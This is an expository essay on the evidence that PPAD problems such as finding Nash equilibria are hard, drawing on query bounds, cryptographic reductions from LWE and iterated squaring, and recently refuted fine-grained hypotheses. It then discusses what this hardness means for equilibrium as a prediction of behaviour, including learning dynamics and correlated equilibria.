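However, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found a polynomial-time algorithm for (ε, δ)-GCircuit for every constant ε > 0 and every δ above 1/5, where δ is the fraction of gates that may be broken. The algorithm computes two sets of values and keeps the better one. Leaving aside constant gates, let $N_1$ be the number of gates that depend on at most one other variable and $N_2$ the number that depend on two.

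One assignment gives each constant its proper value and sets everything else to 0. This satisfies all $N_2$ gates with two variable inputs, because sums, differences, "or" and "and" output 0 when both inputs are 0, and a comparator with equal inputs may output anything. At most $N_1$ gates fail, such as a "not" gate whose input and output are both 0.

The algorithm gets the other set of values by cutting the circuit's loops. By allowing at most $N_2/4$ gates to fail, plus an arbitrarily small fraction of the rest, it can break the circuit into pieces of constant size with no loops between them. It then solves the pieces in order, trying all values on a fine grid for each. Let $F$ be the number of gates that fail under the better of the two sets of values. Apart from the small fraction, $F \le N_1$ and $4F \le N_2$, so $5F \le N_1 + N_2$ and at most about a fifth of all gates fail.

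For Pure-Circuit the limit is lower. Suppose every variable is an input to exactly one gate. Then a circuit has as many PURIFY gates (one input, two outputs) as gates with two inputs and one output, so at most half of all gates have two inputs. Cutting the loops requires giving up at most a quarter of the two-input gates, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time for every δ above 1/8. Neither 1/5 nor 1/8 is known to be the exact threshold, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos call proving hardness for any explicit value of δ a major open problem.

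## How strong is the evidence that PPAD problems are hard?

PPAD-completeness means that equilibria can be found in polynomial time if and only if End of the Line can be solved in polynomial time, but it doesn't show that either problem is hard. The theorem would still be true if someone found polynomial-time algorithms for both.

Nobody is close to proving that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm, because that would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a valid answer one bit at a time. For circuits on 100-bit strings, the first question is whether some valid answer begins with 0. This question is in NP, because such an answer can be checked quickly, so it would be easy to settle. The result fixes the first bit, a similar question fixes the second, and a hundred questions find an end of a path. Even if P ≠ NP, PPAD problems might, as far as anyone knows, all have fast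 algorithms, and a reduction from satisfiability can't exclude this unless NP = coNP. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), writes that he believes P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime. The case for the hardness of PPAD therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

### Algorithms that only evaluate the function

Daskalakis and colleagues say that all known algorithms for Brouwer's problem treat the function as a black box, evaluating it at chosen points without using any information about how it works. Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved in 1989 that every such algorithm needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case. They hid the fixed point at the end of a long path that winds through the cube, so an evaluation away from the path shows only that the path doesn't pass there.

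The argument is easiest to follow in End of the Line, with the circuits replaced by an opponent who answers queries about a node's successor and predecessor and makes up the graph along the way. If the algorithm queries a new string, the opponent declares it isolated. If it queries the latest node on the path from $0^n$, the opponent names a new string as the successor. Each query uses at most one new string, so the opponent can answer almost $2^n$ queries without revealing an end. The bound carries over to Brouwer functions in three dimensions, because the colour of a cubelet in the tube construction depends on only a few values of $S$ and $P$.

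This bound does not apply to an algorithm that reads the circuits or the payoff table. For example, linear programming solves zero-sum games without evaluating Nash's map.

Complexity theorists often state such results in terms of an oracle, a device that any program can use to answer questions of a fixed kind in one step. In the 1990s Paul Beame and colleagues constructed oracles with which PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. Many standard arguments remain valid when every program can use the same oracle, so these arguments can't show that PPAD is easy. They can't show that it is hard either, because there are also oracles with which P = NP, and PPAD is easy with those.

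### Games that defeat Lemke–Howson

The Lemke–Howson algorithm reads the payoff table, so showing that it can be slow requires separate examples. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel found some in 2004. In their games with $d$ strategies per player, the number of steps grows at least as fast as $\varphi^{3d/4}$, or about $1.43^d$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio, whichever missing label the user chooses. Leaving constant factors aside, $d = 100$ gives about $5 \times 10^{15}$ steps, which would take about 150 years at a million steps a second.

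Although Lemke–Howson takes exponential time on these games, another method solves them quickly. Their only equilibrium uses every pure strategy, so it can be found by guessing that all strategies are used and solving linear equations. Savani and von Stengel therefore extended the construction to games with unequal numbers of strategies, where trying one support after another also takes exponential time on average. Even so, the examples show only that these two methods can be slow, and Lemke–Howson appears to be efficient on games that arise in practice.

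### Turning a long computation into a path

Cryptography offers evidence that applies to all algorithms. It relies on problems whose instances a computer can generate quickly and that seem hard on typical inputs. If such a problem reduces to End of the Line, a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria would break the cryptography built on that problem.

The usual construction starts from a long computation, such as iterated squaring, in which each step is easy but the result seems impossible to find without doing every step. Take the product $N$ of two secret primes, start from some number $g$, and square repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by $N$ each time. With $N = 77$ and $g = 2$, the sequence is 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. Anyone who knows the primes can skip steps, but nobody knows a shortcut that works without them.

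The states of a computation form a path, but End of the Line also needs a circuit that computes each state's predecessor. For repeated squaring modulo $N$, that means finding square roots, which is hard. Making the computation reversible, as in the PSPACE proof, creates extra path ends that are easy to find. To remove these, cryptographers attach to each state its number $i$ and a short proof that it is the $i$-th state. A verifier circuit checks the proof, and strings that fail the check become isolated nodes. The task is then to find a string that passes the check and has a given huge number $T$. Pietrzak, Kamath and colleagues, in *Cryptographic Hardness of PPAD via Non-Interactive Arguments*, trace this problem, called Sink of Verifiable Line, to work by Abbott, Kane and Valiant in 2004 and by Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen in 2015.

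The way back comes from a pebble game based on Bennett's work on reversible computation. Each node of the graph is a small set of labels, pictured as pebbles on numbered positions. You may place or remove a pebble at position $i$ only if there is one at $i-1$, because the label there lets you recompute the label at $i$. Position 0 always counts as occupied. Two pebbles can reach position 3:

$$\varnothing \to \{1\} \to \{1,2\} \to \{2\} \to \{2,3\}.$$

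Every move is reversible. For instance, recomputing label 1 from the start leads from $\{2\}$ back to $\{1,2\}$. With $j$ pebbles the scheme reaches position $2^j - 1$ in $(3^j-1)/2$ moves, so a computation of $2^{100} - 1$ steps becomes a path whose nodes hold at most 100 labels. If the verifier accepts only correct labels, this is the only path, and its last node contains the result.

The proofs must be unique as well as short. A second accepted proof for the same state would add a node off the main path and might create a stray end. Later constructions allow such nodes, provided that finding one is infeasible.

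### From obfuscation to Fiat–Shamir

Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen made the labels unpredictable by computing the label of $i$ with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The successor and verifier circuits contain this key, so they must be scrambled before publication. The construction assumes that this can be done with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. With the key hidden, the only apparent way to reach the end of the line is to run the successor circuit $T$ times.

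The evidence was weak in 2016. Obfuscation was then the only known source of PPAD hardness, and Rosen, Segev and Shahaf pointed to "new devastating attacks" on the candidates for it in *Can PPAD Hardness be Based on Standard Cryptographic Assumptions?* (2016). Jain, Lin and Sahai have since built obfuscation from three specific assumptions. Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues consider these assumptions well founded but less thoroughly examined than others in cryptography (*PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring*).

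In 2019 Arka Rai Choudhuri and colleagues did without obfuscation by using proofs that one can update as the computation proceeds. Krzysztof Pietrzak's protocol for iterated squaring shows how this works. Suppose a prover claims that squaring 2 four times modulo 77 gives 9. The prover reveals the midpoint, 16, which splits the claim into two: two squarings lead from 2 to 16, and two lead from 16 to 9. The verifier picks a random number $r$ and merges them into a single claim, that two squarings lead from

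$$g' = g^r\mu \quad\text{to}\quad h' = \mu^r h,$$

where $g$, $\mu$ and $h$ are the start, midpoint and end. For $r = 3$ this gives 51 and 58, and squaring 51 twice does give 60 and then 58. In the groups the protocol uses, if either half of the claim is false, the merged claim is true for only a few values of $r$. Further rounds halve the number of squarings until the verifier can check the claim directly.

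Each label on a path must include a proof that can be checked without interacting with the prover. The Fiat–Shamir method makes this possible by replacing the verifier's random choice with the output of a hash function, a public function whose outputs look random, applied to everything the prover has sent. Proving a claim about $2^t$ squarings then requires proving three claims about $2^{t-1}$ squarings (the first half, the second half and the merged claim). The final proof contains only the midpoint and the proof of the merged claim. The whole computation takes about $3^t$ small steps.

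Choudhuri and colleagues also applied this to counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. The prover claims that a polynomial $p$ sums to $y$ over all 0/1 inputs. It sends the polynomial $p_1$ that results from leaving the first variable free and summing over the others. The verifier checks that $p_1(0) + p_1(1) = y$, picks a random $\beta$, and continues with the claim that the sum over the other variables, with the first set to $\beta$, is $p_1(\beta)$. A false polynomial of degree $d$ agrees with the true one at no more than $d$ points, so a random $\beta$ rarely lets a cheating prover succeed.

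The hash function is the doubtful part because it is fixed and public, so a cheater can search for a false claim that happens to receive a convenient challenge. A proof exists if the hash function is replaced with a truly random function that everyone can query, which cryptographers call the random oracle model. In November 2026, *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* removed the assumption about counting as well. It proves that a random function alone is enough to generate PPAD instances that no algorithm making polynomially many queries can solve with more than negligible probability.

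Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* that nearly all the cryptographic results establish hardness for UEOPL, a much smaller class whose instances describe a single path along which a score rises. In the random oracle model, however, an algorithm with unlimited computing time can solve UEOPL instances with polynomially many queries, so the new proof could not use a verifiable line. Its instances come instead from a hypergraph that Yamakawa and Zhandry had used to separate quantum from classical algorithms. Nobody has shown that these instances remain hard when a concrete hash function replaces the random oracle.

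### Learning with errors and its successors

The verifiable-line constructions can use hash functions whose security follows from a standard assumption, the hardness of learning with errors (LWE). LWE is the problem of solving many random linear equations in $n$ unknowns modulo $q$, each with a small error added. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would solve them. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) shows that solving these random instances is at least as hard as solving standard lattice problems in the worst case.

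In *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that PPAD is hard on average if no algorithm can solve LWE within some sub-exponential running time. A month earlier, in *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Kalai and Zhang (2020) had also needed an assumption about counting satisfying assignments. In *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from the Decisional Diffie-Hellman Assumption*, Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2022) obtained a similar result from an equally strong assumption about the problem of distinguishing $g^{ab}$ from a random group element given $g$, $g^a$ and $g^b$, instead of LWE.

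Cryptographers usually require only that no polynomial-time algorithm break a scheme, and these theorems leave open the possibility that LWE meets that standard even though PPAD is easy. In 2022 Bitansky and colleagues ruled this out by also assuming that iterated squaring is hard. They showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would give one for LWE or for iterated squaring. Their instances stay hard even for a solver who sees the random bits that generated them. Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, replaced the assumption about iterated squaring with one about polynomial-time computations in limited memory.

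The newest version, published by Choudhuri in 2026, needs no public-key encryption. It assumes that two problems are hard. The first, the short integer solution problem (SIS), is to find a short nonzero integer vector $z$ with $Az \equiv 0$ modulo $q$, given a random matrix $A$. The second is a planted search problem, in which a computer generates puzzles that each hide a solution of $\ell$ bits. The assumption is that circuits of size up to $2^{\gamma\ell}$, for some constant $\gamma > 0$, almost never find a solution.

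The lattice assumptions have held up so far. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) says a sub-exponential algorithm for LWE would be a breakthrough, and *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026) reports that none is known even for quantum computers. *Beyond LWE* (October 2026) examines what would follow from a break of the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to LWE, but only as a hypothetical. *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime* (Czyżewska, Drabik and colleagues, October 2026) gives a faster algorithm for a variant of SIS with unusually many columns, reducing the time from $q^{O(n)}$ to $q^{o(n)}$, which is still far from polynomial.

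Iterated squaring and the Diffie–Hellman problem are more vulnerable to quantum computers, since a large one could solve both with Shor's algorithm. Pietrzak and colleagues list deriving PPAD hardness from the polynomial hardness of LWE alone as an open problem. Such a proof would be evidence that PPAD problems are hard for quantum computers too. Nobody has derived PPAD hardness from the hardness of factoring either.

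Bitansky and colleagues mention an older hardness proof that relied on a problem about bilinear groups and on the exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis is now known to be false, so the proof no longer provides evidence of hardness. This also affects planted search. If a circuit of size proportional to $\ell$ could check solutions, the new algorithm for 3-SAT would find them in time $2^{o(\ell)}$, and the planted search assumption would fail for those puzzles. The assumption can still hold for puzzles that take a polynomially larger circuit to check, because the corresponding formula then has too many variables for the algorithm to help.

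### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

AI models refuted three widely used hardness hypotheses that month.

| Problem | What the hypothesis ruled out | New running time |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: do three of $n$ numbers add up to zero? | $n^{2-\delta}$ for any $\delta > 0$ | $n^{1.9992}$ |
| Shortest paths between all pairs of $n$ nodes | $n^{3-\delta}$ for any $\delta > 0$ | $n^{2.9995}$ |
| 3-SAT with $n$ variables | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ |

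The first two results come from Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, which computes selected entries of a matrix product and skips work that only the other entries need. Reductions that theorists had designed to prove other problems hard then turned this algorithm into faster ones for 3SUM and shortest paths. The speed-up is tiny. For a billion numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is less than 2 per cent below $n^2$, and it falls to half of $n^2$ only at about $2^{1250}$ numbers.

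None of this gives a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD. 3SUM and shortest paths already had polynomial-time algorithms, and the hypotheses about them concerned only the exact exponent in the running time. A polynomial-time reduction from End of the Line to 3SUM would have made PPAD easy even with the older 3SUM algorithm. The 3-SAT algorithm applies to End of the Line, but its running time is far above any polynomial.

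The claim that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm is also harder to refute than a claim about an exponent, because a slightly faster algorithm would not be enough. ETH for PPAD is more like the hypotheses that were refuted, so it deserves less confidence.

Bill Gasarch writes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he believes P ≠ NP partly because of the Cook–Levin theorem, which established that satisfiability is NP-complete. He knew of no comparable theorem behind the 3SUM, APSP and ETH hypotheses. The evidence that PPAD problems are hard is somewhere in between. PPAD has complete problems, but a fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for a much smaller class of problems than NP.

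The refutations do weaken one argument for hardness, that many able people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. People had worked on 3SUM and shortest paths for decades. PPAD problems have had fewer attempts than satisfiability and the tens of thousands of problems equivalent to it, which researchers in many fields have tried to solve. Papadimitriou defined PPAD only in the 1990s, and until late 2005 the experts who proved the three-player case hard expected the two-player case to have a fast algorithm.

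The cryptographic reductions partly make up for this. A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would give a sub-exponential attack on LWE, so the long, unsuccessful search for such attacks is also some evidence that equilibria can't be found in polynomial time.

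## Does the theorem undermine Nash equilibrium as a prediction of behaviour?

Economists use Nash equilibrium to predict what people will do, and Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has one. But Daskalakis and colleagues argue that if the fastest computers would need longer than the age of the universe to find an equilibrium of some game, it is absurd to expect people to arrive at one. Kamal Jain makes the point more briefly: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market" (quoted in Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016, *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*).

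Suppose that a computer could imitate each player's decisions at a reasonable speed, and that the players reached an equilibrium after a reasonable number of moves in every game. The computer could then find the equilibrium by imitating the whole group, which would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD. So if PPAD problems are hard, any group of players that a computer can imitate this way will fail to reach equilibrium in a reasonable time in some games, whatever rules the players follow.

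This conclusion depends on four premises: that PPAD is hard, that a computer could efficiently imitate whatever players do, that the hard games resemble games people actually play, and that equilibrium predicts behaviour only if players reach it.

People might be better than computers at finding equilibria, but there is no evidence of this. Large numbers of people do not help much either. If a search takes $2^n$ steps, a million people who share the work perfectly can only handle an $n$ that is larger by about 20. A more promising defence of Nash equilibrium is that the players may start with something the computer lacks, such as a custom they all already know to follow. In that case nobody has to search, and the dispute is about whether a prediction has to explain how players reach the equilibrium.

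### Hard games and typical games

PPAD-completeness concerns the worst case, and many games are easy to solve. If two players have ten strategies each, a computer can try all of the roughly one million pairs of supports. Linear programming solves zero-sum games of any reasonable size. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found a polynomial-time approximation scheme for anonymous games with few strategies. In an anonymous game, a player cares how many others choose each action but not who they are, which is often true of drivers on congested roads.

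Random games are easy to solve too. Suppose two players have $n$ strategies each, and all payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if each player's strategy is the best of their $n$ replies to the other's, which happens with probability $1/n^2$. There are $n^2$ pairs, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average, and for large $n$ the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that a large random game almost always has an equilibrium in which each player mixes just two strategies, and a computer can find it by trying all small supports.

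However, the payoffs in a market or an auction don't look like independent random numbers. For example, a random game is zero-sum with probability zero. Smoothed analysis, a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis, starts with any game and adds a little random noise to each payoff. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented the method to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice although it can take exponential time. If hard games were rare exceptions, the noise would make them easy.

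Adding small random noise to the payoffs does not make equilibria easy to find, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the noise changes each by at most σ. Every expected payoff then changes by at most σ, so an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-approximate equilibrium of the original. With $n$ strategies per player, finding a $1/n$-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so an algorithm that quickly solved games with noise of size $1/(2n)$ would give a fast randomised algorithm for all of PPAD. Chen, Deng and Teng drew this conclusion in 2006, and Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein extended the hardness to noise of constant size in 2020.

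Finding an equilibrium can also be hard in games that nobody designed to be hard, such as congestion games. In these games, players choose sets of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. A pure equilibrium always exists, and players who keep switching to faster routes one at a time eventually reach one. But Alex Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, and in some congestion games with two strategies per player the switching takes exponentially many moves. If all players have the same routes available and delays don't jump too sharply, players who ignore small improvements get close to equilibrium quickly.

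### Gains too small to matter

People rarely bother about a gain of a fraction of a per cent, so it may be enough to predict an approximate equilibrium, but these can also be hard to compute. For two players, the best known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of at most about 0.31. A player could then still gain almost a third of the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game, which few people would overlook. An error of 0.01 is a more plausible tolerance, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known to achieve it. In games with many players, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for some constant errors.

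A larger tolerance also makes the prediction vaguer. An approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one, so a prediction that nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy may allow behaviour quite different from any Nash equilibrium.

### When players know only their own payoffs

The argument so far assumes that the players know the whole payoff table. In practice, people usually know their own payoffs but have to guess other people's. Suppose Alice knows only the first player's payoffs and Bob only the second's. Communication complexity measures how many bits they must exchange to agree on an equilibrium. Both may compute for as long as they like, so a lower bound in this setting doesn't depend on whether P ≠ NP or on any other unproved hypothesis.

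Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε > 0, two players with $N$ strategies each must exchange at least $N^{\varepsilon}$ bits to find an ε-approximate equilibrium. With $n$ players who have two actions each, the bound is $2^{\varepsilon n}$ bits, even if a fraction ε of the players may act arbitrarily. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour had earlier proved an exponential bound for exact equilibria. As *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) points out, their proof used a game whose equilibrium probabilities take exponentially many bits to write down, a difficulty that approximate equilibria avoid.

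The new proof starts with End of the Line and splits the information about each node between the two players. Alice holds a long list of bits for each node, Bob holds a position in that list, and the bit at that position helps to determine where the path goes next. Finding an end of a path then takes exponentially many bits of communication. The proof turns the graph into a Brouwer function $f$, and the function into a game like Rubinstein's, in which Alice tries to match her point $x$ to Bob's point $y$, and Bob tries to match $y$ to $f(x)$. Neither player can compute $f$ alone, so Bob's payoff also rises when he names the node near $x$ and his positions for it, and Alice's rises when she answers with the correct bits. Her answers determine the value of $f(x)$ in Bob's payoff. Alice's payoff function therefore depends only on her lists, and Bob's only on his positions.

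This limits how fast players can learn from experience. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player uses only its own payoffs and what it has seen the others do. In each round, a player reveals which of its $N$ strategies it chose, which takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. So if an uncoupled rule reached an approximate equilibrium within $T$ rounds, Alice and Bob could simulate it by exchanging about $2T\log_2 N$ bits. With $n$ players and two actions each, a round reveals only $n$ bits, so some games take exponentially many rounds.

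Mika Göös and Rubinstein raised the two-player bound to $N^{2-o(1)}$ in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018). Each player has $N^2$ payoffs, so the players can do little better than reveal them all. Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), contrast the bound for general games with smooth fictitious play in zero-sum games. In smooth fictitious play, players mostly respond to the opponent's average past behaviour, and in zero-sum games the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

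The exponential communication bound for many players applies only to games in which each player's table has $2^n$ entries. In a graphical game with two actions and three neighbours per player, each table has 16 entries, so the players could announce them all. They would still have to compute an equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete for this class of games. Players also need little communication when the tolerance is large enough. For two players and an error of about 0.382, a number of bits polynomial in $\log N$ is enough.

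### Can any learning rule reach equilibrium?

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game, however long the players wait. Economists often reply that players will reach equilibrium eventually, but this result shows that under any such rule there are games where they don't. The proof uses Jordan's game and works the same way for our three-player version of it.

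Suppose that $q_1, q_2, q_3$ change at rates that depend smoothly on the current profile, and that each player's rate doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that player 3 is indifferent when $q_1 = y$ instead of ½, the only equilibrium becomes $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must stop there, so player 1's rate must be zero at that profile. Since player 1's rate doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, it must also be zero at $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in the original game, for every $y$ near ½. Near the equilibrium, player 1's rate therefore doesn't respond to $q_1$. The same holds for the other two players and their own probabilities.

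The matrix of derivatives of the three rates therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Nearby profiles return to equilibrium in the stable way that Hart and Mas-Colell require only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the sum is zero. The proof uses only the fact that players don't know each other's payoffs, and it needs only games arbitrarily close to the original. It doesn't assume that players try to increase their payoffs.

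Randomness and memory offer a way round this. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. Remembering only one round isn't enough in some games, but it is in most large ones. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies games without ties in which the number of players is large compared with the number of actions each has. In almost all such games that have a pure equilibrium, some series of best responses leads to one from any other profile. Players who sometimes repeat their last action and sometimes switch to a best response will eventually follow such a series by chance. This may take a very long time, however, and the communication bounds apply to random rules too.

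Milionis and colleagues considered all continuous rules without randomness or memory, including those in which players know each other's payoffs. Their counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the set of all profiles does not, no such rule can bring every profile to the loop in the strong sense they require, much as one can't continuously shrink a disc onto its rim while leaving the rim in place. A similar result holds for ε-approximate equilibria with ε up to about 0.09, and that version still holds when the payoffs change slightly.

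The rule of heading straight for one equilibrium does work for exact equilibria of nondegenerate games, but Biggar and colleagues proved that even a single step of it is hard to compute. The direction in which the rule moves from a single profile gives a line that passes through an equilibrium, and they show that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes polynomial time. If the direction could also be computed in polynomial time, P would equal PPAD. They conjecture that P would equal PPAD if any rule that reaches equilibrium in all games were easy to compute at each profile. This doesn't follow from PPAD-completeness, because the rule might need exponentially many steps. They proved a weaker version, in which the rule also comes with an easily computed score that improves at every step. If such a rule existed, finding equilibria would be in PLS and PPAD would equal CLS. They also give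 evidence that a proof of the full conjecture would have to use details of how the rule is computed, not just where it moves from chosen profiles.

### Equilibrium as a resting point

Many economists use equilibrium to describe where play can stay once everyone expects it, rather than the process by which players get there. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because other drivers do, and they didn't need to compute an equilibrium to learn this. Equilibrium also matters for a logical reason. If a published forecast said what every player would do, and all of them believed it, it could come true only if it described an equilibrium, because otherwise some player would gain by acting differently.

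Hart and Mas-Colell accept this distinction. They cite Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's result that rational players are in equilibrium if each knows their own payoffs and the others' strategies. Players who follow an uncoupled rule have exactly this information, but they may never converge. Staying in equilibrium is less demanding than reaching it. An equilibrium is also easy to verify, because once somebody announces a profile, each player can check their own part and say whether they object.

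PPAD-completeness does not refute this defence, because the theorem concerns finding an equilibrium, not recognising one. But the defence supports only a conditional forecast, that play will reach an equilibrium if it settles down. An economist who wants to predict behaviour in a new market, where there is no custom to observe, must also compute the equilibrium, and faces the same problem as the players. The theorem therefore seriously weakens equilibrium as a forecast for large, unfamiliar games, where Nash's guarantee of existence seemed most useful. It has little effect on equilibrium as an account of established conventions, or of games that are small or zero-sum.

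### Correlated equilibrium

One response is to predict something easier to find, such as a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a mediator's private recommendations. Let $\mu_s$ be the probability that the mediator draws the profile $s$, and let $s^{p \to k}$ be the same profile with player $p$'s choice replaced by $k$. Nobody can gain by disobeying if

$$\sum_{s \,:\, s_p = j} \mu_s \bigl(u^p_s - u^p_{s^{p\to k}}\bigr) \ge 0$$

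for every player $p$ and every pair of strategies $j$ and $k$. These inequalities are linear in $\mu_s$. For two players with a hundred strategies each there are 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 inequalities, which linear programming handles easily. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy $\mu_s = x^1_{s_1} x^2_{s_2}$, which isn't linear.

The three-player game has a correlated equilibrium that is better for everyone than its Nash equilibrium. Let the mediator choose with equal probability among the six profiles

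$$000 \to 001 \to 011 \to 111 \to 110 \to 100 \to 000.$$

When the mediator recommends 0 to player 1, player 2's recommendation is also 0 in two of the three possible profiles, so player 1 succeeds with probability 2/3 by obeying and 1/3 by disobeying. The same is true for every other player and recommendation. Each player earns 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 when all toss fair coins, because the mediator never recommends 010 or 101, where everyone earns 0.

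Players don't need a mediator to reach a correlated equilibrium if they repeat the game. The arrows show what happens if the one player who is failing switches strategy each time. If the players follow this cycle forever, they never reach the Nash equilibrium, but the frequencies with which they play each profile form a correlated equilibrium.

This is an instance of a general fact about regret. A player's regret for not playing $k$ in place of $j$ is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, if it had played $k$ every time it played $j$. If every player's regret is at most ε for every pair of actions, the observed frequencies satisfy the inequalities above to within ε. Simple uncoupled rules achieve this whatever the others do, with regrets that shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. One such rule, also due to Hart and Mas-Colell, makes a player switch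 to $k$ with a probability proportional to its regret for not having played $k$. With $n$ players and a fixed number of actions each, players can also find an exact correlated equilibrium by exchanging polynomially many bits, whereas even an approximate Nash equilibrium can require exponentially many.

But correlated equilibrium gives a weaker prediction than Nash equilibrium. It describes how often each strategy profile occurs over a long period and leaves open what happens in any one round. It also requires a common signal or a shared history, so it doesn't describe strangers who meet once and choose independently. And there are usually many more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria, since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and so is any mixture of Nash equilibria.

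### When recommendations must not reveal good or bad news

Adding requirements can make correlated equilibria as hard to find as Nash equilibria. In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues studied constant-expectation correlated equilibria, in which a player expects the same payoff whatever the mediator recommends. The six-profile distribution has this property, since the expected payoff is 2/3 after every recommendation.

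Their motivating example shows why the property matters in games with several stages. Two people want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. A fair coin toss between the two concerts is a correlated equilibrium in which each expects 3/2. Now suppose player 1 can first decide to stay at home for a payoff of 5/4. Going out seems better on average, but if the mediator hands out complete plans in advance, player 1 expects only 1 after seeing "Stravinsky" and stays at home.

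Every Nash equilibrium has constant expectations, so a solution always exists. For a fixed number of players, an approximate solution is easy to find. A computer tries every combination of expected payoffs on a fine grid and solves a linear program for each. With two players and a grid spacing of 0.01, that means about 10,000 programs. With many players, finding an approximate solution is PPAD-hard, even for a constant error. The hardness holds in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. It applies for every allowed deviation from constant expectations below 1/24, provided that players can gain only a sufficiently small constant amount by disobeying.

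The proof removes the benefit of correlation. Take a polymatrix game, and let $d$ be the amount that a player gains from choosing 1 instead of 0, which depends on the others' choices. Build a new game in which the player earns

$$\tfrac12 + \alpha d \ \text{ for choosing 0}, \qquad \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d \ \text{ for choosing 1},$$

with $0 < \alpha < \tfrac12$. A player obeys a recommendation of 0 only if the expected value of $d$ given that recommendation is at most zero, and obeys a recommendation of 1 only if it is at least zero. If both recommendations occur, constant expectations require α times the first value to equal half the second. A number that is at most zero can equal one that is at least zero only if both are zero. The player is then indifferent whatever the mediator recommends. In a polymatrix game, expected payoffs depend only on how often each player chooses each action,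 so these separate frequencies form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

With only two players, the problem is PPAD-hard if the error must be exponentially small. The hardness result also holds for stochastic games, even with only two rounds of play, if the mediator reveals complete plans in advance and draws its recommendations independently for each state. The problem may still be easier for a mediator who coordinates recommendations across states. For game trees, the membership proof of November 2026 shows that finding exact correlated equilibria of this kind is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding Nash equilibria.
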